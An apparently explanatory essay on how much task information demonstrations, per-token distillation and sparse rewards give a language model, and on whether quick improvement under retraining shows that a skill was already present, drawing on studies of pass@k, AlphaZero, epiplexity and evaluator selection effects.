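A person's solution is often hard for a model to predict, because people skip steps and differ in style. It may carry many bits per token, but much of that information will be about the writer's habits. This fits Du and colleagues' suspicion about why human solutions helped their model so little.

Li and Liu point out that a stronger model's solutions may contain behaviour that the model in training, usually called the student, would never have produced. However, the student may not learn the right part. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a research post by an AI company, cites earlier findings that a student can learn its teacher's style and confidence but not its accuracy.

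Demonstrations can also come from the model's own attempts, if the trainer keeps only the successful ones. The model picks each token partly at random, so a 500-token attempt still has a surprise of about 500 bits at the rate assumed above, but those random picks contain no information about the task. Morris and colleagues write that the attempts hold no useful signal for improving performance until someone adds the reward.

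The filter's contribution is easy to work out. If the pass rate is *p*, every successful attempt is 1/*p* times as common among the successes as among all attempts. Keeping only successes therefore adds

log₂(1/*p*) bits

of information about the task for each attempt kept. With a pass rate of one in four, that is 2 bits, on top of 500 bits of text that the model could have written anyway. With a pass rate of 1 in 1,024, it is 10 bits, but the trainer has to collect 1,024 attempts on average to find one success. The scheme in which Greenblatt and colleagues kept the best 64 attempts out of 640 adds at most about 3.3 bits per attempt kept, and some of that only reflects which problems were easy.

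A hundred successful attempts by a model that passes one time in four supply about 200 bits about the task, while a hundred 500-token solutions from a stronger model could supply up to 50,000. If the model improves equally fast when retrained on either set, the improvement from its own attempts is much better evidence that it already had the skill.

Training a model on its own unfiltered samples should in principle teach it nothing. But when Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). The suggested explanation is that any small batch of answers differs by chance from what the model writes on average, and training pushes the weights towards those differences. The old answers are then no longer typical of the model, and the errors build up. So training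 can change a model noticeably even when the text has plenty of surprise but no information about the task.

### Feedback on every token

Another weakness of ordinary imitation is that the student trains only on texts that someone else wrote. If it makes an early mistake, it may end up in a situation that none of the demonstrations covered. *On-policy distillation* avoids this by having the student write the attempts while a stronger model, the teacher, grades each token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes these grades as a dense reward rather than a sparse one.

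In Thinking Machines Lab's version, the grade for a token is

log *p*(teacher) − log *p*(student),

where the two probabilities are those that the teacher and the student gave to that token after the same preceding text. If the student gave a token a probability of 1/2 and the teacher gave it 1/64, the grade is −6 + 1 = −5 bits, and training makes the token less likely. When the two models agree on every token, all the grades are zero and there is nothing left to learn.

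One example is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and got it wrong, because the ice would have melted. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to tokens that began the phrases where the student went wrong. The wrong answer at the end got almost no penalty, since it followed predictably from the reasoning before it. A single mark of "wrong" for the whole attempt would not have shown where the student went wrong.

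Thinking Machines Lab argues that when a teacher model scores each token of a student's attempt, the number of bits grows with the attempt's length, whereas a single reward gives a fixed number. This makes the signal about as rich as a written demonstration, but the number of bits is an upper limit on what the signal can convey, for the same reasons as with a demonstration. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examines a variant for writing code, in which the teacher is the student itself, shown extra feedback. In 45% to 71% of cases, teacher and student disagreed most on a token unrelated to the program's logic, such as one in a comment. The token where they disagreed most was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases.

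The teacher can also convey less than it knows, because it only grades what the student writes. A student that lacks the relevant knowledge may never produce the tokens that the teacher would reward. Thinking Machines Lab therefore generally starts with ordinary imitation and then uses on-policy distillation.

How fast a model learns depends a lot on which of these signals it gets. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and the model took 70 steps to reach its final level. The lab then used the trained model to teach the original one, grading every token, and the original reached the same level in fewer than ten steps. Both runs started from the same model and taught the same skill, so the difference in speed is not evidence of what the model could do beforehand.

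In a further run, the student trained on a single problem, which was to find the limit of an expression with two cube roots. It still came close to its teacher's score on AIME problems. But over twenty steps it made 5,120 attempts at that one problem, and the teacher graded every token. Even if the attempts averaged only 100 tokens, one training example would have produced more than half a million graded tokens.

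## How much a sparse reward can tell a model

Suppose a sparse reward marks each attempt only right or wrong, however long the attempt is, and the model passes with probability *p*. A pass then carries −log₂ *p* bits and a fail carries −log₂(1 − *p*) bits. Passes make up a share *p* of the attempts and fails make up the rest, so the average for one attempt is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

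This average is the entropy of the mark. It is highest, at 1 bit, when the model passes half the time, and it falls towards zero as the result becomes more predictable.

| Pass rate | Bits from one pass | Average bits per attempt | Average attempts to the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.011 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 | 100,000 |

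A rare pass carries a lot of information, but the model has to make many attempts to get one. At a pass rate of 0.001, a thousand attempts supply about 11.4 bits, and most of that comes from the one pass they contain on average.

These figures are upper limits, like those for demonstrations. For example, a model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so each mark carries about 0.81 bits. But that information is about the answer to that one question and may not help the model with the next.

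### What one update can carry

Most reward training of language models uses policy-gradient methods. After each attempt, the training program computes a change to the weights that would make that attempt more likely. It multiplies this change by the attempt's *advantage*, which is the attempt's score minus the average score, often the average for the same problem. A negative advantage reverses the change, making the attempt less likely.

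Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post about training small add-ons to a model instead of all its weights, contains a proof that such an update can carry very little information about the task. The update is

*G* = *S* · Adv, where *S* = ∇ log *p*_θ(τ).

Here τ is the attempt, θ is the model's weights, and *p*_θ(τ) is the probability the model gave the attempt. ∇ is the gradient, a list with one number for each weight, showing how much log *p*_θ(τ) would change if that weight changed slightly. Adv is the advantage, a single number.

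*G* may contain billions of numbers, but almost all of them come from the model itself. What the model lacks is *R*, the rule that determines which attempts earn a reward. The proof limits the mutual information *I*(*G*; *R*), which is the average number of bits that *G* reveals about *R*:

*I*(*G*; *R* | history) ≤ *I*((*S*, Adv); *R* | history) = *I*(Adv; *R* | *S*, history) ≤ *H*(Adv).

"History" means the model's current weights and all the training so far. The first inequality holds because the program calculates *G* from *S* and Adv, and a calculation cannot add information that was missing from its inputs (the data-processing inequality). The equality holds because the model wrote the attempt without access to *R*, so *S* alone contains no information about it. The last inequality holds because no quantity can provide more bits than its own entropy. If the advantage can take only *B*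 different values, its entropy is at most log₂ *B*, or 1 bit for two values, regardless of the model's size.

Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, so the marks could supply at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards and no demonstrations for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. Those 5.3 million attempts could supply at most 5.3 million bits. Both totals assume a full bit per attempt. At a pass rate of 10%, Thinking Machines' 320,000 attempts would supply at most about 150,000 bits.

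The thousand demonstrations in *s1* could have supplied up to about 4.7 million bits in 26 minutes, nearly as much information as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire reward training.

Thinking Machines restrict the claim to policy-gradient methods with one reward at the end. A system that also learns to predict what it will observe could get much more from each attempt. The proof also assumes that the model writes its attempt without information about *R*. This assumption fails for a coding model that runs the tests while it works. What the model writes next depends on the error messages, so the attempt itself contains information about what passes.

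The limit also doesn't apply to how much the model's behaviour changes. A few bits can be enough to switch a model from one habit to another, and some models improve even when the rewards are random.

### Behaviours that never appear

A behaviour with pass rate *p* first appears after about 1/*p* attempts on average, and training cannot reward a behaviour that never appears. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the weights don't change. Many methods compare attempts at the same problem in groups. With 32 attempts in a group, about 72% of groups contain no pass at a pass rate of 0.01, rising to about 97% at a pass rate of 0.001.

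A failed reward test is therefore weak evidence that a skill is absent. In one scheme, Greenblatt and colleagues ran fifty rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in total. If a model passed once in 100,000 attempts, there would be a 73% chance of seeing no pass in a run of that size. An evaluator who sees no pass in *n* attempts can be 95% confident only that the pass rate is below about 3/*n*. A model that could do the task but never tried would also fail every attempt, just like a model that could not do it. Demonstrations avoid this problem because the model does not have to find the behaviour itself.

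A successful reward test is easier to interpret in one respect, because nobody shows the model a solution and so the first passes must come from the model. But an evaluator could have found those first passes by sampling the original model the same number of times, without the risk of teaching it anything. Many apparent successes of reward training could have been found this way.

Rewards can also take a model further than sampling would. In the earlier ten-step example, the model gets each step right one time in ten, so it completes the whole task only once in ten billion attempts. If the training set also includes problems with only two of those steps, the model passes one in a hundred of them, and the rewards for those passes can make each step more reliable. The model can then start solving problems with four steps. It may eventually solve problems with all ten, in which case whoever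 added the easier problems to the training set helped teach it to do so.

### Making rare responses common

When developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, it is possible to write down the ideal result of the training exactly. For a given prompt, let *p*₀(*y*) be the original model's probability for a response *y*, let *q*(*y*) be its probability after training, and let *R*(*y*) be the reward. The training tries to maximise

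average of *R*(*y*) − β × average of log(*q*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)),

where both averages are over the trained model's responses and log is the natural logarithm. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *q* has moved from *p*₀. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best possible *q*, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. This requires *R*(*y*) − β log(*q*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) to be the same for every response, and solving for *q* gives the formula in Li and Liu's paper:

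*q*\*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) · exp(*R*(*y*)/β).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal training thus multiplies the probability of each response the model could already give by a factor that depends only on that response's reward.

If a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, training multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A pass rate of one in a thousand becomes 96%, and one in 100,000 becomes 18%, but one in a billion becomes only about one in 45,000. A pass rate of zero stays at zero. Training raises the probability of every correct method by the same factor, so a model that used one correct method nine times as often as another still does.

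The final pass rate can appear to jump as β falls. With a starting pass rate of one in a thousand, it is only 13% at β = 0.2 but 96% at β = 0.1. Li and Liu explain that a rare response becomes more likely than a common one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of the common response's original probability to the rare one's.

The formula treats every prompt separately and leaves out how training finds good responses. A real training run can reinforce only the responses it samples, and because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, training on one problem changes its answers to others.

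### Few bits, all about the task

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that pretraining provides between a thousand and a million times as much information as rewards do for the same amount of computing. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and late in pretraining, when the model can predict much of the text, each token still supplies roughly 3 bits. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem, and a later version wrote about 23,000, but the reward for each attempt supplies at most one bit. On long software tasks, an attempt may take a million tokens.

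The gap is widest for skills that a model rarely shows. At a pass rate of one in 100,000, a correct answer given as a demonstration carries 16.6 bits, while a mark carries 0.0002 bits on average. A model that almost never succeeds therefore has almost nothing to learn from in reward training, which may help explain why such training seems to bring out only what a model can already do.

Yet reward training often improves models within tens of steps, which would be surprising if it were hopelessly inefficient. The most likely explanation is that most of the bits in pretraining are irrelevant to any particular task. Even the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay acknowledges that the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth little, whereas success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to it. Morris and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. When training could adjust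 only a few parameters, rewards improved their model more than demonstrations did, even though demonstrations carry far more bits.

The two positions are compatible. A model that already knows English and algebra may need only a small correction to solve more problems, and a few thousand relevant bits could supply it. Rewards could not practically teach English from scratch, because a model that knew no English would almost never pass.

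A short reward run therefore gives better evidence of prior competence than a set of long demonstrations. Ten steps at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate of 512 attempts per step supply at most 5,120 bits, about as much as ten 500-token solutions. A model that becomes good at mathematics from so little information must already have had most of what it needed. But it may still have lacked something small and essential, such as the right order for steps it could already carry out.

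### More problems solved, or the same ones more often

If rewards only reweight what a model can already do, the original model should solve the same problems as the trained one given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* tests this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The paper compares how well models solve mathematics, programming and image-based problems before and after reward training. The models include LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they made 128 to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

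The trained models did better on a single attempt, and the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and maths problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The researchers also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a single run, with these results in per cent:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
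|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. Over the next 300 steps, the single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, so the later training seems to have taught the model much that was specific to the training problems.

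The fall in the 256-attempt columns is larger than the reweighting formula can explain. Ideal reweighting would make no problem harder, because it would shift probability from wrong responses to every correct one. Real training evidently loses some correct responses. A small penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent this, and in one comparison the trained model solved far fewer problems in 128 attempts with the penalty than without it.

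On the thirty AIME problems from 2024, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. On a range of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original had solved 19 of those. The programming result is stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Luck matters much more in the AIME. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The original model had solved seven problems at least once but less than 5% of the time. The researchers set one aside as ambiguous and found at least one valid argument for five of the other six.

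Such judgements are difficult. The paper prints two AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning, but one of them reaches the right answer, 73, through two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The model adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. Its equation is right, so the solution is more than a guess, but a strict marker would not accept it.

### Longer runs and larger samples

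ProRL (2025), which introduced a recipe for much longer reward training, argued that such comparisons had focused on specialised subjects in which the original models were already well trained. It reported that long training could greatly expand a model's reasoning in other subjects.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *The Invisible Leash?*. Four of the seven authors had also worked on ProRL. They compared ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter models with the original model from which those were trained, using up to 8,192 samples per problem in mathematics and up to 16,384 on a collection of puzzles. For the second version of ProRL, the trained and original models both found the same 2,388 solutions. The trained model found 48 that the original missed, and the original found 175 that the trained model missed.

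Rewards produced some successes that sampling had missed, especially on a few kinds of puzzle, such as colouring the points of a network so that neighbours differ. These gains were rare in most of the models. They were more common in OLMo-2, a 1-billion-parameter model whose original version solved far fewer of the maths problems than the other models did. It gained 83 solutions and lost 104, so about a tenth of the solutions it could find after training were new.

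With 8,192 attempts per problem, the original model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and ProRL solved 83.3%. This comparison is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues counted any correct final answer, whatever the reasoning behind it, and random guessing with that many attempts would solve more than 99.9% of the problems. They also found that reward training makes a model's answers less varied. A model with more varied answers has more chances to be right by luck, so luck may explain some of the original model's lead.

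In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues also object that the gap closes with more attempts only on tasks where the original model already does fairly well. Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of one standard set of maths problems within 256 attempts before any reward training, which left almost no room for new successes. These studies show that reward training often makes existing solutions more reliable, but they do not rule out other effects.

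### Skills built from parts

To find out whether rewards can create a skill, researchers have built tasks that the original model could not have seen. Yuan and colleagues invented a set of operations on strings of letters and taught a model each one by next-token prediction. After being rewarded for single operations, the model was better at those but still could not combine them. When the rewarded problems required combining operations, even in simple ways, the model learned to do so and could handle longer combinations than it had trained on. The ability also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations.

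Results on ordinary mathematics support the same conclusion. In *OMEGA* (2025), reward training on separate maths skills improved them, often to above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models were trained on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of three-problem chains, against 40% after training on single problems. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 78%, against 58% after training on single problems. These single-attempt scores cannot show whether the original models would have solved the chains with more attempts.

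What a model can learn from rewards depends on the strategies it already knows. *Select and Improve* (2026) used demonstrations to teach some models to reason only forwards, some only backwards, and others both ways. Rewards helped the forwards-only and backwards-only models with longer problems until their accuracy levelled off at about 60% and 50% respectively. Each of these models improved on only one of the two types of problem. The models that knew both strategies did better because the rewards led them to use the right one for each type, not because they discovered a third.

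The arrangement of a skill's parts also affects how soon a model learns it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reward training, models could handle more numbers and new forms of expression. They mastered calculations that split evenly into two halves before those that formed one long chain, and some lopsided ones remained difficult.

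The most detailed evidence comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with rules for replacing groups of letters. If one rule turns *ae* into *c* and another turns *bc* into *a*, the model can reduce *bae* to *a* in two steps, or learn a shortcut that does both at once. The pretraining data contained only single steps, and the reward depended only on the final letter and the format of the answer. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check each step the model wrote.

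They also limited answers to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, which implies an average pass rate below roughly one in 11,000. After reward training, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts. The original model might have solved some of these problems one rule at a time with a higher token limit, in which case the new skill was the shortcut and not the underlying reasoning.

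The same experiment suggests why a few bits of reward can do more than a large amount of text. When Abdulsalam and colleagues trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts, it improved faster at first than with reward training, then levelled off. Some successful attempts contained invalid steps that happened to do no harm, and the model learned to imitate those too. Reward training also used the failed attempts, so a step that appeared more often in failures than in successes became less likely, even if it had occurred in some successes.

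The shortcuts depended on pretraining. Models that had seen reductions mostly as isolated steps never learned to use them reliably, while models that had seen longer chains of reductions did. When the researchers gave one model more reductions without the longer chains, it did about as badly as a model that had seen few reductions.

They then repeated the test on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, with logic circuits that it had to simplify. They first used demonstrations to teach it to remove one component at a time. That version solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fitted within the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reward training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. Every solution used a valid shortcut. In seven of nine circuits, the model also correctly applied a shortcut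 that neither the demonstrations nor the reward training had required. This is good evidence that rewards can create a skill, although the model probably would not have got far without first learning the single steps from demonstrations.

### When a reward run stops being a brief test

Short runs mostly change how a model presents what it can already work out. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through reward training on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. About 86% of the total strengthening of features happened in the first 50 training steps, mainly in features for layout, such as breaks between steps in a solution and the symbols around formulas.

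The researchers marked every answer twice, once strictly, requiring the right answer in the right format, and once leniently, requiring only the right answer. Brief reward training raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% but changed the lenient score much less. Strengthening the layout features in the original model, with no reward training, raised its strict score to 19.2%. Much of the apparent gain in mathematics therefore came from putting answers where the marking program could find them.

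In a related model, Du, Tang and colleagues selected 29 school word problems that the original got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, and that the trained version got right. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5% of its attempts were correct.

After 2,000 further steps, the first model's lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which better formatting cannot explain. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' artificial language, shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single steps at about 12,500. Someone using retraining to test the original model would have seen it get better at the steps it already knew if they had stopped in the first few thousand rounds. By the end, the model had learned a new way of solving problems, which the tester might have credited to the original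 model.

No fixed number of steps separates revealing a skill from teaching one, because a step can contain a handful of attempts or thousands, and models differ in how much they need to learn. Evaluators can learn more by sampling the original model many times on the problems that the retrained model newly solves. If the original model also solves them, and its reasoning holds up, the rewards probably made an existing skill more reliable. If it doesn't, the skill may be new or may be too rare for sampling to find. Saving copies of the model during the run also helps, because a model that improves within the first few hundred attempts has received at most a few hundred bits of reward by then.

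## Does fast learning show that the skill was already there?

If a model becomes good at mathematics after only a few thousand bits of reward, it is natural to think that it brought most of the skill with it. The full argument has five premises:

1. A learner without the skill needs at least *K* bits of information to acquire it.
2. The training supplied at most *B* bits.
3. *B* is far smaller than *K*.
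4. So the rest of the information came from the model.
5. What the model contributed was the skill itself, and not just a general ability to learn.

The conclusion is that the model had prior competence, meaning that it had the skill before the retraining test began.

The argument works very well for arbitrary facts. Suppose someone picks a ten-digit number at random, which takes about 33 bits to specify, and the training consists of ten yes-or-no answers about it. Those answers can come out in only 1,024 different ways, so they can lead a learner to at most 1,024 different numbers. The chance that the right one is among them is about one in ten million. More generally, if 2ᴷ possibilities are equally likely and only one is right, a learner who gets *B* yes-or-no answers finds the right one with a probability of at most

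2ᴮ⁻ᴷ.

A model that can recite the number after such training almost certainly knew it already. But unlike a random number, a good deal of algebra or chess can be worked out by a capable learner, so each premise needs a closer look for skills like those.

### What a success or a failure is worth

A retraining test rarely proves anything outright, so it helps to compare two probabilities: the chance of the result if the model had the skill, and the chance of the same result if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model had the skill, after the test, are

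odds before the test × (chance of the result with the skill ÷ chance of the result without it).

The numbers in this table are invented. In this example, the evaluator believes before the test that the model has a 50% chance of having the skill.

| Training and result | Chance if the skill is present | Chance if it is absent | Probability of prior competence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations succeed | 0.98 | 0.70 | 58% |
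| Demonstrations fail | 0.02 | 0.30 | 6% |
| Rewards succeed | 0.60 | 0.02 | 97% |
| Rewards fail | 0.40 | 0.98 | 29% |

For instance, after a success with rewards, which give the model little information, the probability that it already had the skill is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.02), or 97%. Demonstrations give the model much more information, so a success with them barely changes the probability, because a model without the skill would probably have succeeded too. A failure with demonstrations is strong evidence that the skill is absent, since a model with the skill would almost certainly have shown it.

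If an evaluator runs both tests, and training on demonstrations succeeds but training with rewards fails, the probability that the model has the skill is about 36%. This generously assumes that the two results are independent given whether the model has the skill. The starting probability also matters. If only one model in a hundred has the skill, a success with rewards raises the probability to just 23%.

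Real failures can also be misleading. A rich signal can fail because it is a bad match for the model, as may have happened with the human solutions in Du and colleagues' experiment. In that case, 0.98 is too high.

When retraining succeeds, what matters most is the chance that a model without the skill would have succeeded anyway. The five premises are meant to show, by counting bits, that this chance is small.

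### Nobody can calculate how much a skill takes

The obvious candidate for *K* is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Writing a program that performs a skill, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did, shows that the skill needs no more bits than that program contains. But the argument needs a proof that no shorter program would work.

Such proofs mostly don't exist. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which says that every formal system has a limit on the program length it can prove a particular string needs, even though nearly all long strings need programs longer than that. The limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. Even ten steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward training might supply more bits than any *K* that someone could prove.

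Even if an evaluator can estimate *K*, description length is a poor guide to how hard a skill is to acquire. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes of code. A short program can play perfectly by minimax, which means following every possible line of play to the end and assuming that both sides always choose their best move. Perfect chess therefore has a description length of only a few thousand bits.

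Ten annotated games could easily contain that many bits, so the argument could never show that a model that played brilliantly after reading them had been able to play beforehand, even though it is hard to believe that anyone could learn brilliant chess from ten games. But minimax would take far too long to run on a full chessboard. A real player needs a way to find good moves in reasonable time, and that takes far more bits to describe.

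### From the rules of chess to mastery

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started with random weights and no knowledge of chess except the rules. For any position, its neural network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. A search then uses those estimates to explore possible continuations and picks a move that is usually better than the network's first choice.

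AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way, and the rules determine whether the result is a win, a draw or a loss. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's choices and its predicted result gets closer to the actual one. As the network improves, so does the search, which then provides better training targets for the network.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the program that had won the 2016 computer chess championship. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero played about 20 million practice games in that time. When fully trained, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. During training, it independently discovered the twelve openings that people play most.

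A game's result carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, so 20 million results carry at most about 32 million bits. But none of those bits came from outside, since anyone with the rules, the program and its random numbers could have generated the same games. People supplied only the rules and a fairly short learning program. If the first three premises held, the fourth would imply that the rest of AlphaZero's skill was in the model from the start, but the model began with random weights.

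AlphaZero's skill came from computation. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks. The result shows that limiting the information a model receives is not enough to stop it from learning a skill. An evaluator also has to limit computation, including the computation the model does in its own attempts. Ordinary retraining tests use far less computation than AlphaZero did, so its result does not show that a brief test will teach a model chess.

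### How much there is to learn depends on the learner

Standard information theory implies that a fixed calculation cannot add information to its input, which makes AlphaZero hard to explain. Finzi and colleagues argue that this limit only makes sense for an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out everything that follows from the rules of the game at once. They define a measure called *epiplexity* for observers with limited computing power.

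Suppose *X* is a dataset and *T* is the time available. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to such data within that time, let *P*\* be the one that minimises

length of *P* + average of log₂(1/*P*(*X*)).

The length is in bits, and the second term is the average surprise that remains when *P* predicts the data. The epiplexity of *X* is the length of *P*\*, which represents the structure in the data that the observer can use. The remaining surprise is the *time-bounded entropy*, which represents everything that looks random to that observer. The output of a good random number generator has almost no epiplexity, even if the generator is a short program, because no observer with realistic computing power can find the pattern.

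One of their experiments uses rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row would look like after 48 steps:

- Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the row, and there was little to learn.
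- Under rule 30, they made no progress at all.
- Under rule 54, they kept improving as they got more computing.

All three tasks have equally short descriptions, yet one is easy, one is practically impossible and one rewards long study.

A further experiment with rule 54 shows that the amount to learn can also fall. Some models had to predict the row after 64 steps directly, and the best of them seem to have learned a growing collection of recurring patterns and how they collide. Other models wrote out intermediate rows first. These did worse with little compute, but above a certain amount they suddenly did better with a much shorter description, probably because they had learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly. By analogy, a language model that can reason at length may need to learn less than one that has to answer at once.

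Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract from a dataset, whether or not that structure helps with the skill in question, so it does not provide the missing *K*. Finzi and colleagues estimated it mainly by training networks from scratch, and they leave its use with pretrained models largely to future work. Their results suggest a better first premise, which is that a learner without the skill needs a certain amount of information, a certain amount of computing, or some mixture of the two. Nobody knows how much computing can replace a given amount of information in mathematics or programming.

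### More skill from the same data

Computation can also change how much a language model gets out of human data. Developers often collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores new answers. They then use those scores to train the language model on its own attempts. They could instead train the language model directly on the preferences. Using a reward model adds no information and may lose some, because the reward model learns from the same preferences and the attempts come from the language model itself.

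Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) asked in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why the longer route works better. They proved that both routes lead to the same result under idealised conditions, the main one being that the reward model and the language model can express exactly the same range of preferences. In their experiments, however, the two routes gave different results.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o preferred a small model's summaries to ones written by people. The rate was 26.2% before preference training and 49.7% after the small model was trained directly on preferences. A second pass over the same preferences raised it only to 52.2%. Replacing the second pass with training on the model's own summaries, scored by a reward model built from the same preferences, raised it to 59.3%.

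The explanation that survived testing is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model can learn a fairly simple standard from the preferences, and the second stage then only has to find summaries that meet it, whereas direct training has to search among all possible ways of writing. Reward models much smaller than the writing model were about as good at picking its best summaries, which fits the idea that the standard is simple.

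If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, so the researchers tried two tasks of that kind. With two-word summaries, the longer route raised the rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other task, the score depended on overlap with a hidden summary written by a person. A judge would have to know the hidden text, and anyone who knew it could write it out. The longer route gave no improvement on this task (0.352 against 0.354). The researchers say they can't conclusively rule out other factors, but two correct predictions are substantial evidence for the explanation.

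By the same logic, a model that can already recognise a good proof might learn to write one with very little outside information. The model would not have been able to write proofs before training, but it would have learned most of what it lacked from its own practice.

### What the evaluator's choices add

The second premise sets a limit on how much information about the task the training supplied. Counting demonstration tokens or rewards gives such a limit only if no other information about the task entered the training, and the evaluator's own decisions can easily add some.

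Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, found this problem in earlier claims about fast learning. Researchers had reported that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but had often used many more to choose the prompt's wording, the training settings and when to stop training. Perez and colleagues call this *tuned* few-shot learning, and use *true* few-shot learning for cases where researchers make those choices using only the same handful of examples.

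One study tested nine models on factual questions, such as where Dante was born, with five examples in each prompt. Each type of question had up to sixteen candidate prompts. The prompt chosen using a large set of extra examples scored five to seven percentage points higher than the one chosen using only the five examples. Choosing one of sixteen prompts conveys at most 4 bits, so a little information about which prompt to use can noticeably raise a model's score.

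Reporting only the best of several training set-ups can also make a model look better without improving it. Suppose a model solves half of all problems of some type, and retraining doesn't change that. On a test of 100 problems, chance will typically move its score by about 5 points. If the evaluator tries twenty set-ups and reports the best score, that score will probably be well above 50%.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit on this kind of exaggeration. On average it is at most

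σ × √(2*I*),

where σ measures the size of the chance variation and *I* is the information that the choice depends on, in natural-logarithm units. Picking the best of *m* results uses at most ln *m*. In the example, the limit is 5 × √(2 ln 20), or about 12 points, and if the twenty scores vary independently the average exaggeration is about 9. An evaluator could easily mistake that for a hidden skill.

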